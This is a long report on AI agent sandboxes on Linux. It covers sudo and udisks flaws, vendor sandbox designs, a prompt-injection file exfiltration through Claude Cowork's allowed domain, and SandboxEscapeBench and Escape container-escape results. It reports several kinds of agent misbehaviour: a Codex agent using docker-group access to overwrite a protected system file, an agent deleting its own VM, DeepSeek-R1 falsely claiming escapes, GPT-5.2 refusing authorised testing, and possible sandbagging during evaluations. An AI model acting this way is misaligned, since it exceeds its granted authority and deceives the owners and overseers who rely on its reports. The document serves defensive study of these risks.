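| CVE-2025-32463 | Sudo used a root directory chosen by the user while it was still evaluating its rules | sudo 1.9.14 to 1.9.17 | sudo 1.9.17p1 |
| CVE-2025-32462 | An option meant only for listing a user's rules on another machine also took effect when running commands | sudo 1.8.8 to 1.9.17 | sudo 1.9.17p1 |
| CVE-2025-6019 | libblockdev and udisks mishandled mount options when resizing certain file systems | Packages in Ubuntu 18.04 to 25.04, among others | libblockdev 3.3.1, or the distribution's updates for both packages |

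The sudo update for CVE-2025-32463 reversed a change from version 1.9.14. Miller also deprecated the feature for choosing a root directory and plans to remove it, because it is error-prone and few people seem to use it. The second sudo flaw mainly affects organisations that distribute one sudoers file to many machines. It does not weaken rules that already apply to all hosts. For an agent process, no_new_privs protects against both flaws.

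The udisks flaw could give root to a local user with an active session at the machine, so it is relevant to agents that people start from a desktop terminal. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6019* says that its default configuration limits the exposure, but that the risk increases if an administrator has loosened polkit rules to treat remote users as local ones.

Stricter rules can also provide temporary protection. *Fixes available for local privilege escalation vulnerability in libblockdev using udisks* (ebarretto, 2025), a post on Canonical's blog, suggests that people who cannot install the update change the polkit default for modifying a device from "yes" to requiring an administrator's password. Canonical recommends this only as a last resort, because package updates overwrite the file that contains the setting, and advises restoring the original setting after updating. In its notices, Ubuntu also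 tells users to restart the computer after the update.

The sudo fixes from June 2025 are no longer enough, because GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, lists another flaw that affects versions up to 1.9.17p2. If sudo failed to give up its privileges before sending an email notification, it continued anyway. Sudo's version number alone can be misleading, because distributions often add fixes to older versions. For example, Ubuntu's *USN-8092-1* lists a corrected package for Ubuntu 24.04 that is still based on sudo 1.9.15p5. Administrators should therefore compare the full package version with the distribution's notice.

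Polkit can protect a daemon only if the daemon consults it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-26104* describes a udisks function that exported an encrypted disk's header without any policy check. The header contains data that can help someone guess the password. Local polkit rules could not have blocked the request, so the remedy was to update udisks. *CVE-2026-26104 udisks2* (Raj, 2026) lists version 2.11.1 as the fix for Fedora.

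## What the makers of agent sandboxes say theirs leave open

An agent's use of a host's delegated authority depends partly on which sandbox its owner chooses. Sandbox makers publish detailed accounts of how their sandboxes work, what runs outside them and which dangers remain. These accounts are good evidence of a product's design and the limits its maker knows about, but they cannot show how many people turn the sandbox on or keep the recommended settings.

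Claude Code and Codex can confine the shell commands that an agent runs on a developer's own computer. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes a sandbox for a whole agent. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a research system that needs no root privileges. Anthropic runs code for its claude.ai chat service on its own servers, in containers that use gVisor. gVisor handles most of a container's system calls itself, so few reach the host's kernel. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's desktop.

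| Product | What confines the agent | What runs outside | Limits the maker admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on Linux | Bubblewrap, a network proxy and an optional seccomp filter | File and web tools, MCP servers, hooks and excluded commands | Commands can read credential files by default, and the proxy does not inspect encrypted traffic |
| Codex on Linux | Bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback | MCP servers, app connectors, browser tools and commands approved to run outside | Other programs may later run files that the agent wrote |
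| OpenShell | Landlock, seccomp, a network namespace, an unprivileged account and a proxy | The gateway, which manages sandboxes and holds the key for the language model | Every address the owner allows is a possible leak |
| Sandlock | Landlock, seccomp and a supervisor | The supervisor and the program that started the sandbox | It does not protect against kernel flaws or hostile use of shared kernel resources |
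| claude.ai | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Anthropic's own network and management services | The parts Anthropic built itself are the weakest |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine with its own kernel | The agent program and local MCP servers | Code can damage the shared folder, and security software on the host cannot see inside |

### Sandboxes around shell commands

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Bubblewrap then gives each command a restricted directory tree and a network namespace with no outside connection. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, internet traffic goes over a Unix socket to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each hostname against a list of allowed domains, which is empty at first. The sandbox's own network control therefore relies on delegated authority, since the proxy makes connections that the agent's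 commands cannot.

By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, but it can read nearly every file the user can, including those that hold passwords and keys. Anthropic supplies no list of credential files to hide, so the user has to name them or turn on a broader setting that hides the home directory.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's own file and web tools follow separate permission rules, so hiding a file from shell commands in the sandbox settings does not stop the file-reading tool from opening it. Local MCP servers run with the user's full access, as do hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points in a session. In *Choose a sandbox environment*, Anthropic therefore considers the shell sandbox insufficient for unattended work and recommends putting the whole Claude Code process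 in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The runtime is a beta package that applies the same isolation to any program.

Codex turns its sandbox on by default. Commands have no network access and can write only to the project folder and temporary folders. As with Claude Code, MCP servers have their own controls, and so do app connectors and browser tools.

If Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces stops the sandbox from starting, OpenAI's *Sandbox* suggests turning the restriction off for the whole machine. Anthropic supplies an AppArmor profile that exempts only bubblewrap, which is better because it leaves the restriction in place for most other programs.

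### Sandboxes built from Landlock and a supervisor

OpenShell applies its restrictions in a fixed order. Privileged helpers first set up the network namespace. The supervisor, which starts the agent, then turns on no_new_privs and installs an early seccomp filter. The agent's process enters the network namespace, switches to an unprivileged account, applies Landlock and finally installs a stricter seccomp filter. The process must switch accounts before applying Landlock because the switch requires files that Landlock then makes inaccessible.

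The stricter filter stops the agent from creating user namespaces and installing further filters, two gaps that many sandboxes leave open. NVIDIA also lists sudo and setuid programs among the threats OpenShell blocks. Its guide lists internet sockets as allowed and several unusual socket types as blocked, but does not specify whether the seccomp filter allows Unix sockets. An owner who shares a host folder with the sandbox should therefore test whether the agent can connect to any daemon through a socket in that folder.

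Sandlock uses Landlock or the seccomp filter to enforce rules that can be set before a command starts, such as which folders the command may write to. When a decision depends on what the command does later, such as which address it tries to contact, the kernel refers the call to a supervisor outside the sandbox.

Sandlock's supervisor copies a network address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, using a duplicate of the command's socket, so that a program can't change the address after the check. When a command tries to start another program, the supervisor may need to inspect the arguments and then let the original call continue. In that case, it first freezes every process that could change the arguments, and refuses the call if it cannot freeze them all.

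An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a slow sandbox would be a nuisance. On the authors' workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a small program's startup time, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. The database Redis ran as fast inside Sandlock as outside it, within normal variation. A short network exchange that passed through the supervisor took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which hardly matters to an agent that waits far longer for each reply from its language model.

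Sandlock also passed all ten of its authors' confinement tests, which covered file access, network addresses, separation between stages of a task, and limits on memory and process count. None checked whether a sandboxed process could reach a daemon through a Unix socket. Sandlock requires Landlock version 6, which restricts abstract sockets but not named ones such as Docker's, so the results provide little evidence about delegated authority on the host.

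Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine for hostile programs from many different customers, because Sandlock shares the host's kernel. Sandlock's memory limits are also weaker than those the kernel can enforce through control groups. They can stop a faulty program that asks for too much memory, but a hostile one may get around them.

### Anthropic's hosted container and desktop virtual machine

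On claude.ai, code runs on Anthropic's servers and its files last only for the session. The code cannot reach the user's computer, so Anthropic was mainly concerned with protecting its own infrastructure and isolating customers from one another. Its engineers regarded gVisor and seccomp as well tested and spent most of their review on the newer parts they had built around these tools. They concluded that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself", and a later failure in Claude Cowork's proxy supported this.

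Claude Cowork originally ran the entire agent inside its virtual machine. No program outside could grant an exception, so neither a persuasive prompt nor a careless click could make a command run on the host. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent program to the host and kept only code execution in the virtual machine, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem.

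Anthropic moved its agent program from the virtual machine to the host. It considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses the code can reach. That holds for the code the agent runs, but a flaw in the agent program itself now affects a process on the user's desktop. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some of them need to work with other programs there. It treats these servers like any other software a user might install and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow.

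The virtual machine also hides the agent's activity from the software many companies use to monitor employees' computers for signs of an attack. That software shows Claude Cowork only as a single virtual machine process. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### How far the documentation can be relied on

Anthropic has become more cautious about what its shell sandbox achieves. *Beyond permission prompts*, which announced the sandbox, described even a successful prompt injection as "fully isolated". An earlier version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* said that the user's system "remains secure" after one. The current version says that sandboxing reduces risk but "is not a complete isolation boundary". The new wording is much more accurate, since the earlier version already listed several ways out of the sandbox.

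Software may not follow its design, even when the design is described accurately. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports a bug that affected people who had allowed no domains, the strictest possible setting. The runtime did not properly enforce its network limits, so sandboxed code could reach the network. Version 0.0.16 fixed this.

A user can find such problems by testing the sandbox on her own machine. Anthropic provides a few harmless commands for this and advises users to have Claude run them. Commands that the user types into Claude Code herself usually run outside the sandbox, so they would not test it.

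### Settings that weaken a working sandbox

People adopt sandboxes partly to avoid interruptions. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced prompts by 84%. Fewer prompts may help people pay attention to those that remain. But the 84% reduction measures convenience and does not show that the sandbox stopped any harmful commands.

The wish to avoid interruptions also explains most of the settings that weaken a sandbox. Each one is a deliberate way to keep an agent working when strict confinement would have stopped it, not a flaw. The products differ most in what they do when part of the sandbox is missing.

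| Product | What happens by default | Stricter choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | If bubblewrap is missing, commands run with no sandbox | Turn on failIfUnavailable, which makes Claude Code exit instead |
| Anthropic's sandbox runtime | If there is no settings file, it starts with built-in limits, so the user's own rules are absent | Test one of the rules after starting it |
| Codex on Linux | If bubblewrap is missing, Codex shows a warning and tries a bundled helper | Install the distribution's bubblewrap package |
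| OpenShell | If the kernel lacks Landlock, the agent runs without Landlock's file restrictions and OpenShell logs a serious warning | Set Landlock to "hard requirement", which stops the sandbox from starting |
| Sandlock | If the kernel's Landlock version is too old, Sandlock refuses to run | None needed |

Continuing with a warning is understandable for a product that many people install on many kinds of machine, but it is a poor choice for an agent that works unattended, because nobody may read the warning until the work is finished.

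**Excluded commands.** A Claude Code user can list commands that should always run outside the sandbox. The Docker client does not work inside it, for example, so Anthropic suggests excluding the specific Docker commands a project needs. An excluded command has the user's full access to files and the network, so an entry that covers every Docker command lets the agent do anything Docker can, including whatever the Docker daemon will do as root.

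Anthropic recommends a narrower change where possible. If a tool fails because it needs access to one more folder or website, the user can often allow that access and keep the tool in the sandbox.

**Retries outside the sandbox.** When a sandboxed command fails, Claude may retry it without the sandbox. Depending on the user's settings, she may get a prompt, or a second AI model may review the command. If she has chosen to bypass permission checks, the retry runs immediately. A rule she wrote earlier to approve a particular command also approves its retry outside the sandbox. She may not expect this, because she probably wrote the rule to avoid a prompt for a sandboxed command.

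Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode, which has a second model review actions, catches about 83% of overeager actions before they happen, so about one in six gets through. Strict sandbox mode turns off these retries, although excluded commands still run outside the sandbox. makandra, a software development firm, strongly recommends strict mode in its guide *Claude Code Sandbox* and expects it to work for most people.

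The same guide recommends opening every Unix socket to the sandbox so that an agent can test web applications against a PostgreSQL database. On Linux, Claude Code's seccomp filter cannot allow only the database's socket. The firm considers the risk acceptable because an agent that cannot run tests would do its job badly or run outside the sandbox more often.

That is reasonable on a machine where the developer's account can reach little besides the database. It is much riskier if she belongs to the docker group, because the same setting lets the agent contact Docker's daemon, which runs as root. It is safer for the test script to start a temporary database and connect to it over loopback. Claude Code's sandbox allows a command to reach servers it started, so this needs no access to the host's sockets.

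**Network rules that don't block requests.** Codex users can turn on network access and separately turn on a proxy that limits it to certain domains. OpenAI says commands can reach any address if network access is on and the proxy is off. In OpenShell, the owner can write rules about individual web requests, for example to let an agent read from a service but not delete anything. By default, OpenShell logs requests that break these rules but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to find mistakes in the rules and then switching to enforcement. If the owner forgets to switch, OpenShell keeps forwarding the requests that the rules were meant to block.

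A code repository can contain its own Claude Code settings, including some that loosen the sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn retries outside the sandbox back on after the user had turned them off in her own settings. An administrator can now require the sandbox, in which case Claude Code ignores any repository settings that would loosen it.

### Files that a trusted program later runs or obeys

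An agent can also gain authority by writing to a file that a more trusted program uses later. The agent does not need to contact that program, and the program may not run until the agent has finished. OpenAI warns that scripts, build steps, package manager hooks and shell startup files are sensitive because other tools or users may execute them outside the sandbox.

If the owner has made a folder writable by the agent, seccomp, capabilities, namespaces and mandatory access control do not stop the agent from writing a file there that the owner's editor or shell later runs. The file then runs under the restrictions on the editor or shell, which are usually much looser than those on the agent.

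Codex and Claude Code both protect some of these files inside the folders the agent can write to. Codex makes the project's Git directory and its own settings directory read-only. Claude Code protects a longer list, including Git hooks, shell startup files, editor settings and the files from which it loads its own hooks and MCP servers. The user cannot exempt individual files from this list without turning off all of the sandbox's file restrictions.

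No such list can cover everything, because an agent has to edit project files to be useful. If a developer asks it to change a build script, it must be able to write to that script, and the developer will probably run the script afterwards. Commands excluded from the sandbox raise the same problem. Anthropic warns against excluding a tool that takes its instructions from a project file, because Claude could write to that file and so control what the tool does outside the sandbox. The remedy is to keep the tool sandboxed or store its instructions where the agent cannot change them.

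On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox runtime makes its list of protected files when it starts, so it does not protect files in a repository that the agent creates or downloads during the session. On macOS, the runtime checks each write as it happens and can protect new files too. Claude Code needs to write to its own configuration folder, and some of the files there can add hooks that run without a sandbox the next time Claude Code starts. Anthropic advises users to deny access to those specific files and, after an unattended session, to review everything the agent could write to.

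Sometimes a trusted program acts on a file before the user has decided whether to trust that file. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code doing this. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository to review someone's changes. The repository's settings contained a hook, and Claude Code ran it during startup, before asking whether she trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running anything from the project's configuration.

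The trusted program may also be the agent itself. Many agents keep notes between sessions or read a file of standing instructions when they start. If a prompt injection gets into one of these files, the agent reads the injection again at the start of every later session. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents store more information between sessions.

For writable files, Sandlock can store an agent's changes separately from the originals, so the owner can review them and then accept or discard them all. Until she accepts them, programs on the host see only the originals. This is a better general remedy than a list of protected files because it covers files that nobody thought to list, but it depends on her noticing a harmful change among many ordinary ones. Claude Cowork has simpler controls, which let the user share a folder as read-only or allow the agent to write to it but not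 delete anything.

### Approved services that can do more than intended

Limits on network access matter most when an agent can read something secret. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent a colleague a phishing message as a test, with instructions to paste into Claude Code. Most of the instructions looked like routine setup, but one told Claude to send the user's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, the model's built-in defences had no basis for flagging them. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the leak, by hiding the credentials or blocking the connection.

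Blocking connections to unknown addresses does not help if an approved service can also carry data away. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers to work, so its proxy allowed traffic to that domain. An outside researcher found that this was enough to leak a user's files:

1. The user's shared folder contained a malicious file with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
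2. Claude followed the instructions and read other files in the folder.
3. It sent them to Anthropic's file storage service, using the attacker's key.
4. The proxy recognised Anthropic's domain and let the upload through, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

The virtual machine worked as intended, but the rule that allowed access to Anthropic's domain also permitted file uploads to any customer's account. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI tools, had covered the case before Anthropic wrote about it.

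Anthropic fixed the leak with a second proxy that examines requests to Anthropic's service. Each virtual machine has a temporary token, and the proxy passes only requests that carry that token, so it rejects any made with an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. The check has to happen on the user's computer because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Claude Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program.

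The new proxy runs inside the same virtual machine as the agent's code. Anthropic says only two of Claude Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if the agent gained root there, because the others depend on the virtual machine's kernel. The proxy's protection probably depends on the agent remaining an ordinary user.

OpenShell avoids a similar leak by giving the agent a local address for its language model. A proxy forwards requests sent there with the owner's key, which the agent never sees. NVIDIA warns owners not to add the model provider's real address to the list of allowed sites, because an agent could then contact the provider directly with somebody else's key.

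For other services, the owner can have OpenShell's proxy decrypt and check individual requests, so she can let an agent read from a service without letting it upload or delete anything. This works best when a request's type and address show what it will do. Some services put the important instruction in the body of the request, so the proxy also has to parse the format those services use.

Claude Code's proxy does not normally decrypt traffic, so it can check only the hostname a command claims to be contacting. Anthropic warns that an agent may be able to send data out through a broad allowed domain such as GitHub's, and that some techniques can disguise a connection to a different host. It advises people who need stronger protection to run their own proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

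An agent can use a password or key without seeing it. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder and have its proxy insert the real key as each request leaves the computer. The agent cannot steal the key, but it can do anything on the service that the key permits. Unless the user names the hosts that should receive the key, the proxy inserts it in requests to every allowed domain. It is safer to name the hosts and use a key that permits only what the task requires.

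## What controlled tests of agents in containers found

Controlled tests measure how often agents escape a sandbox. In a typical test, an agent works in a container with a deliberate weakness and tries to read a file on the host. The main example is SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks that the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, released in March 2026. The security company Escape published a smaller test in December 2026, which also included two properly configured containers.

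### How SandboxEscapeBench works

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), each task places a secret string, called a flag, in a file on the machine outside the container. The agent succeeds only if it submits the exact string, so it gains nothing by falsely reporting an escape. The outside machine is a virtual machine, which keeps an agent that leaves the container away from the researchers' own computers.

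The agent gets a shell and, in most tasks, root inside the container. It can reach the host and the internet over the network but has no search tool. It is told that it is helping ethical security researchers, may do whatever the challenge requires, and must get out of the container, but it isn't told what the weakness is. Nobody monitors the attempt, so the agent doesn't need to hide what it does.

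Four tasks involve orchestration software such as Kubernetes, eight involve the runtime, which creates and starts containers, and six involve the host's kernel. Grouping the tasks by cause instead of by layer is more useful to an owner, because weaknesses in the same layer can need different fixes. For example, an exposed Docker socket and an outdated copy of runc, the program Docker normally uses to start containers, are both runtime weaknesses, but an update fixes only runc.

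| Cause | Tasks | What is wrong | Difficulty (1 to 5) | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated authority | 2 | The agent can send requests to the host's Docker daemon, or has a Kubernetes account that may create containers | 1 to 2 | Withhold the socket, or narrow the account's permissions |
| Excess privilege | 6 | The container has very broad capabilities, a writable host folder or access to the host's processes | 1 to 3 | Remove whatever the agent's work does not need |
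| Known software flaw | 10 | The kernel or the container software has a published bug | 3 to 5 | Install updates |

A security expert rated the tasks' difficulty by estimating how long a professional would need, from less than ten minutes for the easiest to an hour or two for the hardest. Two other experts rated the tasks independently and mostly agreed to within one level.

Every task on the two lowest levels involves delegated authority or excess privilege, and every task on the two highest involves a software flaw. The newest of the ten flaws became public in 2024, so a host with current updates should have none of them. Updates would not affect the other eight tasks, because their software is doing what its configuration allows.

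### The first results

The researchers first tested nine models, giving each one five attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. The table gives overall results for five of the models, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Runs in which it escaped | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 39% to 59% |
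| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 19% to 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 11% to 27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 9% to 24% |

These intervals treat each run as independent, but five attempts at the same task will often have the same outcome. The results are therefore a less certain guide to other containers than the intervals suggest.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of runs (26% to 56%) on the seven tasks of middle difficulty, and neither solved any task on the two highest levels. Their overall escape rates of about 50% therefore combine very different results at different levels. Opus 4.5's overall rate of 49% is about 44 escapes in 90 runs, about 14 of them on the middle level. That leaves about 30 escapes for the six easiest tasks, which had 30 runs in total. An owner who leaves Docker's socket in a container should expect a capable agent to escape nearly every time it tries.

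Many runs cost about a dollar. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. This trend is for all tasks combined, and an agent may fail every attempt to exploit a particular weakness at smaller budgets but succeed at a larger one. An agent's failure to escape in a short test is therefore weak evidence that a container is secure.

The researchers also tried telling GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness they were facing. With budgets under 100,000 tokens, both models did much better with the hint, which suggests that without it they spend much of their early effort looking for the weakness. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. The obscurity of a misconfiguration may delay an agent, but it isn't reliable protection.

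GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5, the older model. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in its training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Refusals probably lowered its score too. GPT-5.2 gave up before using all its tokens in 92% of its failed runs, and about 46% of all its runs contained language that resembled a refusal, often a request for proof of authorisation. Its score therefore reflects willingness as well as ability, and a different prompt might have raised it.

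By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 falsely reported success in 87% of its failed runs and submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run. Anyone who uses an agent to test a sandbox should therefore check for hard evidence, such as the contents of a planted file, rather than rely on the agent's report.

### Newer models and larger budgets

Within about two months, the researchers had newer models to test and raised the limit to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts. It escaped in 76 of its 90 runs, or about 84%.

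Counting a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once is a generous standard. A model that escapes in 30% of its attempts has an 83% chance of escaping at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). That standard is appropriate when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed. If the owner would notice the first failed attempt and stop the agent, the success rate per attempt is more relevant.

Marchand and colleagues compare Mythos Preview's 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, but they don't explain why this is higher than the 49% in their first results. The 56% would match solving 10 of the 18 tasks at least once, which is the measure they use for Mythos Preview. Even then, the two models had very different token budgets, so the comparison overstates how much the models improved. Claude Opus 4.6 is a better comparison because it had the same budget as Mythos Preview. It failed in 31 of its 90 runs.

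Many of the newer models' failures occurred because the agent broke the environment it was working in.

| Model | Failed runs, out of 90 | Failed runs in which the sandbox stopped responding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

Attempts to exploit kernel flaws typically crashed the whole virtual machine, while attempts to exploit the container software usually broke only the container. In both cases, the agent could no longer run commands. On the harder tasks, success rates levelled off as the token budget grew, but the crashes make it impossible to tell whether the models had reached the limit of their ability.

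The researchers counted crashes as failures because a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and end the agent's access. That is a sensible way to score escapes, but a failed escape can still harm the system's owner. A kernel crash on a shared server, for example, stops everyone else's work.

### Routes that the researchers had not planned

During development, models found four unintended ways to reach the flag. In two cases, the old kernel in a task contained a second published flaw, which the model used instead. The researchers closed these routes by removing a kernel feature from one task and a capability from the other.

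The other two routes required no flaw in the kernel or the container software. The container could reach the host's login service over the network, and the service still accepted the virtual machine software's publicly known default credentials. The researchers turned off password logins and made the software replace its default key. Blocking the container's network access to the host would have been a further safeguard.

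These two cases resemble delegated authority, because a program on the host accepted the agent's request under its own rules while the container's restrictions stayed in place. A review of the container's seccomp filter, capabilities and namespaces could have missed the problem. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* cites one of the unplanned routes as an example of how easily gaps appear even when security-conscious people design the set-up. Owners with less expertise probably leave more gaps.

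### Properly configured containers

Every SandboxEscapeBench task contains a weakness, so the results can't show how often agents escape from an updated container with sensible settings. Marchand and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to treat "plain Docker isolation" as insufficient by default. They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which does not consider a shared kernel a strong security boundary on its own. The centre recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with further restrictions on the container inside it.

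A small test by the security company Escape provides the missing comparison. An Escape researcher describes it in *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article in Help Net Security. Escape has a commercial interest in the subject because it stands to gain customers when readers worry about their own configurations.

The researchers used 11 containers, nine with a misconfiguration and two they hardened. One hardened container used runc, and the other added gVisor. Four Claude models made 63 attempts, each with a $2 budget. As in SandboxEscapeBench, the agent had to read a secret string from a file on the host. In the prompt, which was the same for every container, the researchers told the agent that the exercise was authorised and that success meant getting out of the container, but they did not identify the weakness.

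Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 all escaped from the first eight misconfigured containers. Haiku, the cheapest model, escaped from five of them, and only Opus 5.5 escaped from the ninth. No model escaped from either hardened container.

Two of the five easiest containers exposed Docker's socket. Only one of them had the Docker client installed, but Haiku escaped from both on its first attempt, each time in less than four minutes and for under 30 cents. An agent can send requests to the daemon without the client, so the owner has to keep the socket out of the container, not just remove the client.

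The other three easy containers had excess privilege. One was fully privileged, one shared the host's process namespace, and one had access to a storage device it did not need. Removing the extra access fixes the problem and rarely affects an agent that only edits and tests code.

The result for the hardened containers is encouraging but rests on few runs. Opus 5 attempted these two containers and the first eight three times each. The total of 63 suggests that the other models attempted each container once, which would mean about 12 attempts on the hardened pair. If agents could escape from such containers 22% of the time, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of no escapes in 12 attempts. The $2 budget also limits what the result can show, since SandboxEscapeBench found that agents do better when they can work for longer.

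The contrast between the two groups of containers is stronger evidence. With the same prompt and budget, the three stronger models escaped all of the first eight containers but neither of the hardened ones. Configuration clearly made a large difference to agents with a small budget.

Escape's researcher also concludes that a model's ability mattered much more than its safety training or careful prompting. The test gives little support for the claim about safety training, because the prompt presented the escape as authorised work, so a well-trained model had no obvious reason to refuse.

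### When the weakness is a software flaw

A virtual machine removes the shared kernel, but it depends on software that can also have flaws. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, a post for the security company Trail of Bits, Dinaburg (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber exploited software flaws to escape three times from a virtual machine on his Linux computer, even after he installed updates. AppArmor stopped another attempt, which targeted a print service on the host that had a known flaw and no packaged fix.

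Some weaknesses combine a flaw with excess access. Escape's researcher mentions a Linux kernel bug, CVE-2026-74580, that went unnoticed for about nine years and could let a local user become root. Tencent found it with help from an AI system and tested five Linux distributions. On four of them, any user could reach the faulty code, but only because the permissions on a device file were too loose. An update fixes the bug, but tighter permissions would have kept ordinary users from reaching it even before anyone knew about it.

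### Conditions that the tests did not cover

The agents in all three tests were instructed to escape. The results show what an agent can do if its user, an attacker or its own reasoning gives it that goal, but not how often an agent adopts the goal by itself. AISI includes this limit in its finding that models can reliably escape common misconfigurations "when prompted to do so". O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, studied how often agents adopt the goal by themselves, giving agents at Anthropic routine tasks in weakened sandboxes.

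An agent may also behave differently because it knows it is being tested. In a separate experiment by AISI, an agent worked out from its surroundings that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. AISI is concerned that such an agent might perform badly to appear less capable. In the escape tests, the prompt described the task to the agents as an exercise, which could have made them more willing to attack the host than in ordinary work. It is therefore unclear whether the results are too high or too low.

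None of the SandboxEscapeBench runs faced monitoring or intrusion detection. A monitored deployment might well do better against the harder attacks, since these often crashed the sandbox. In Escape's test, the stronger models made between 7 and 22 attempts before giving up on a container, and each attempt could have triggered an alert. Monitoring has much less time to work when the weakness is an exposed daemon or excess privilege. Sonnet 5 escaped from each of Escape's five easiest containers in under a minute, and most successful SandboxEscapeBench runs took fewer than 25 messages, so an alert that somebody reads the next morning would come too late.

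The tests also can't show how many real machines have these weaknesses, because the researchers chose the weaknesses in each task and did not survey machines in use. AISI does describe exposed Docker sockets and privileged containers as common, particularly in developer tools and quickly built prototypes. A success rate of nearly 100% on such a container is a reason to check for the problem, but it does not mean that most agents could escape from their current containers.

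The results apply only partly to the sandboxes that Claude Code and Codex place around shell commands on Linux. Those sandboxes normally run commands under the developer's account, while most SandboxEscapeBench tasks give the agent root inside a container. Some of the capability tasks would be harder or impossible without root. The Docker result applies more directly because it does not depend on the agent's privileges.

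None of the 18 SandboxEscapeBench tasks involves a sudo or polkit rule. The closest case in Escape's test is a container with a capability that takes effect only when a process starts a setuid program. Opus 5.5 escaped from that container and from the other eight misconfigured ones. Setting no_new_privs prevents a process from gaining privilege this way.

Containers are a poor place to study sudo and polkit. An agent that already has root inside a container has no use for sudo, and most containers do not run the system services that use polkit. A proper test would give an agent an ordinary account on a complete Linux system with one overly broad sudo or polkit rule, and put the flag in a file that only root can read. It would also need a second machine with a properly narrow rule, so that the researchers could tell whether the broad rule was what let the agent read the flag.

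## Incidents in which agents used authority nobody meant to give them

In May 2026, a developer reported that Codex had overwritten a live, protected system configuration file on the developer's computer even though it could not use sudo. Codex was running under an account in the docker group, whose members can have the Docker daemon act as root, and it used that access to change the file. Unlike the agents in the controlled tests, it apparently had not been told to escape from anything.

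### The Codex agent in the docker group

The evidence for this case is one person's account, which spread through a Hacker News post titled *Codex just found a "workaround" of not having sudo on my PC*. According to a secondhand blog post, *Security Blind Spot of Docker Proven by AI Agents*, the developer later asked Codex how it had made the change, and Codex replied that sudo was unavailable but that it had access to the docker group. One Hacker News commenter called the story fake because the developer had not published the full log.

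The technical part is easy to believe, since capable agents in controlled tests nearly always escaped when they could reach Docker's socket. Whether Codex acted without prompting is less certain and, as a commenter pointed out, depends on the original request. The developer may have welcomed the change if they had asked Codex to restore that file, but they had not agreed to it if Codex was debugging something else and the file was blocking its work.

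No security mechanism failed here. Codex could not use sudo, and the Docker daemon accepted a request from an account entitled to make it. An agent without sudo may therefore still be able to act as root, so its owner also has to check which groups its account belongs to. An agent that doesn't need Docker should run under an account outside the docker group.

Commenters disagreed about who was at fault. Some blamed the developer, because Docker's installation does not add anyone to the docker group and its guide warns about the consequences. Others replied that people install Docker as one item on a long checklist and can't be experts on every program they use. A third view was that a gap in a machine's configuration is not permission to use it, so the agent should have explained the option and waited for an answer. One commenter wanted agents to use whatever they could find, since a job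 that involves many agents can't stop for a question at every obstacle. In this case asking would have been better, because a short delay does less harm than an unwanted change to a system file.

But an owner cannot rely on the agent to ask. One commenter suggested a standing instruction to stop whenever the system refuses access. Another had added a similar instruction to an agent's instruction file, and a few minutes later the agent tried to grant itself a permission and deleted the virtual machine it was running on. That is only an anecdote, but Anthropic gives a general reason to expect such failures, which is that instructions and training affect what a model tends to do, while only its environment limits what it can do.

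Other people in the discussion described similar behaviour:

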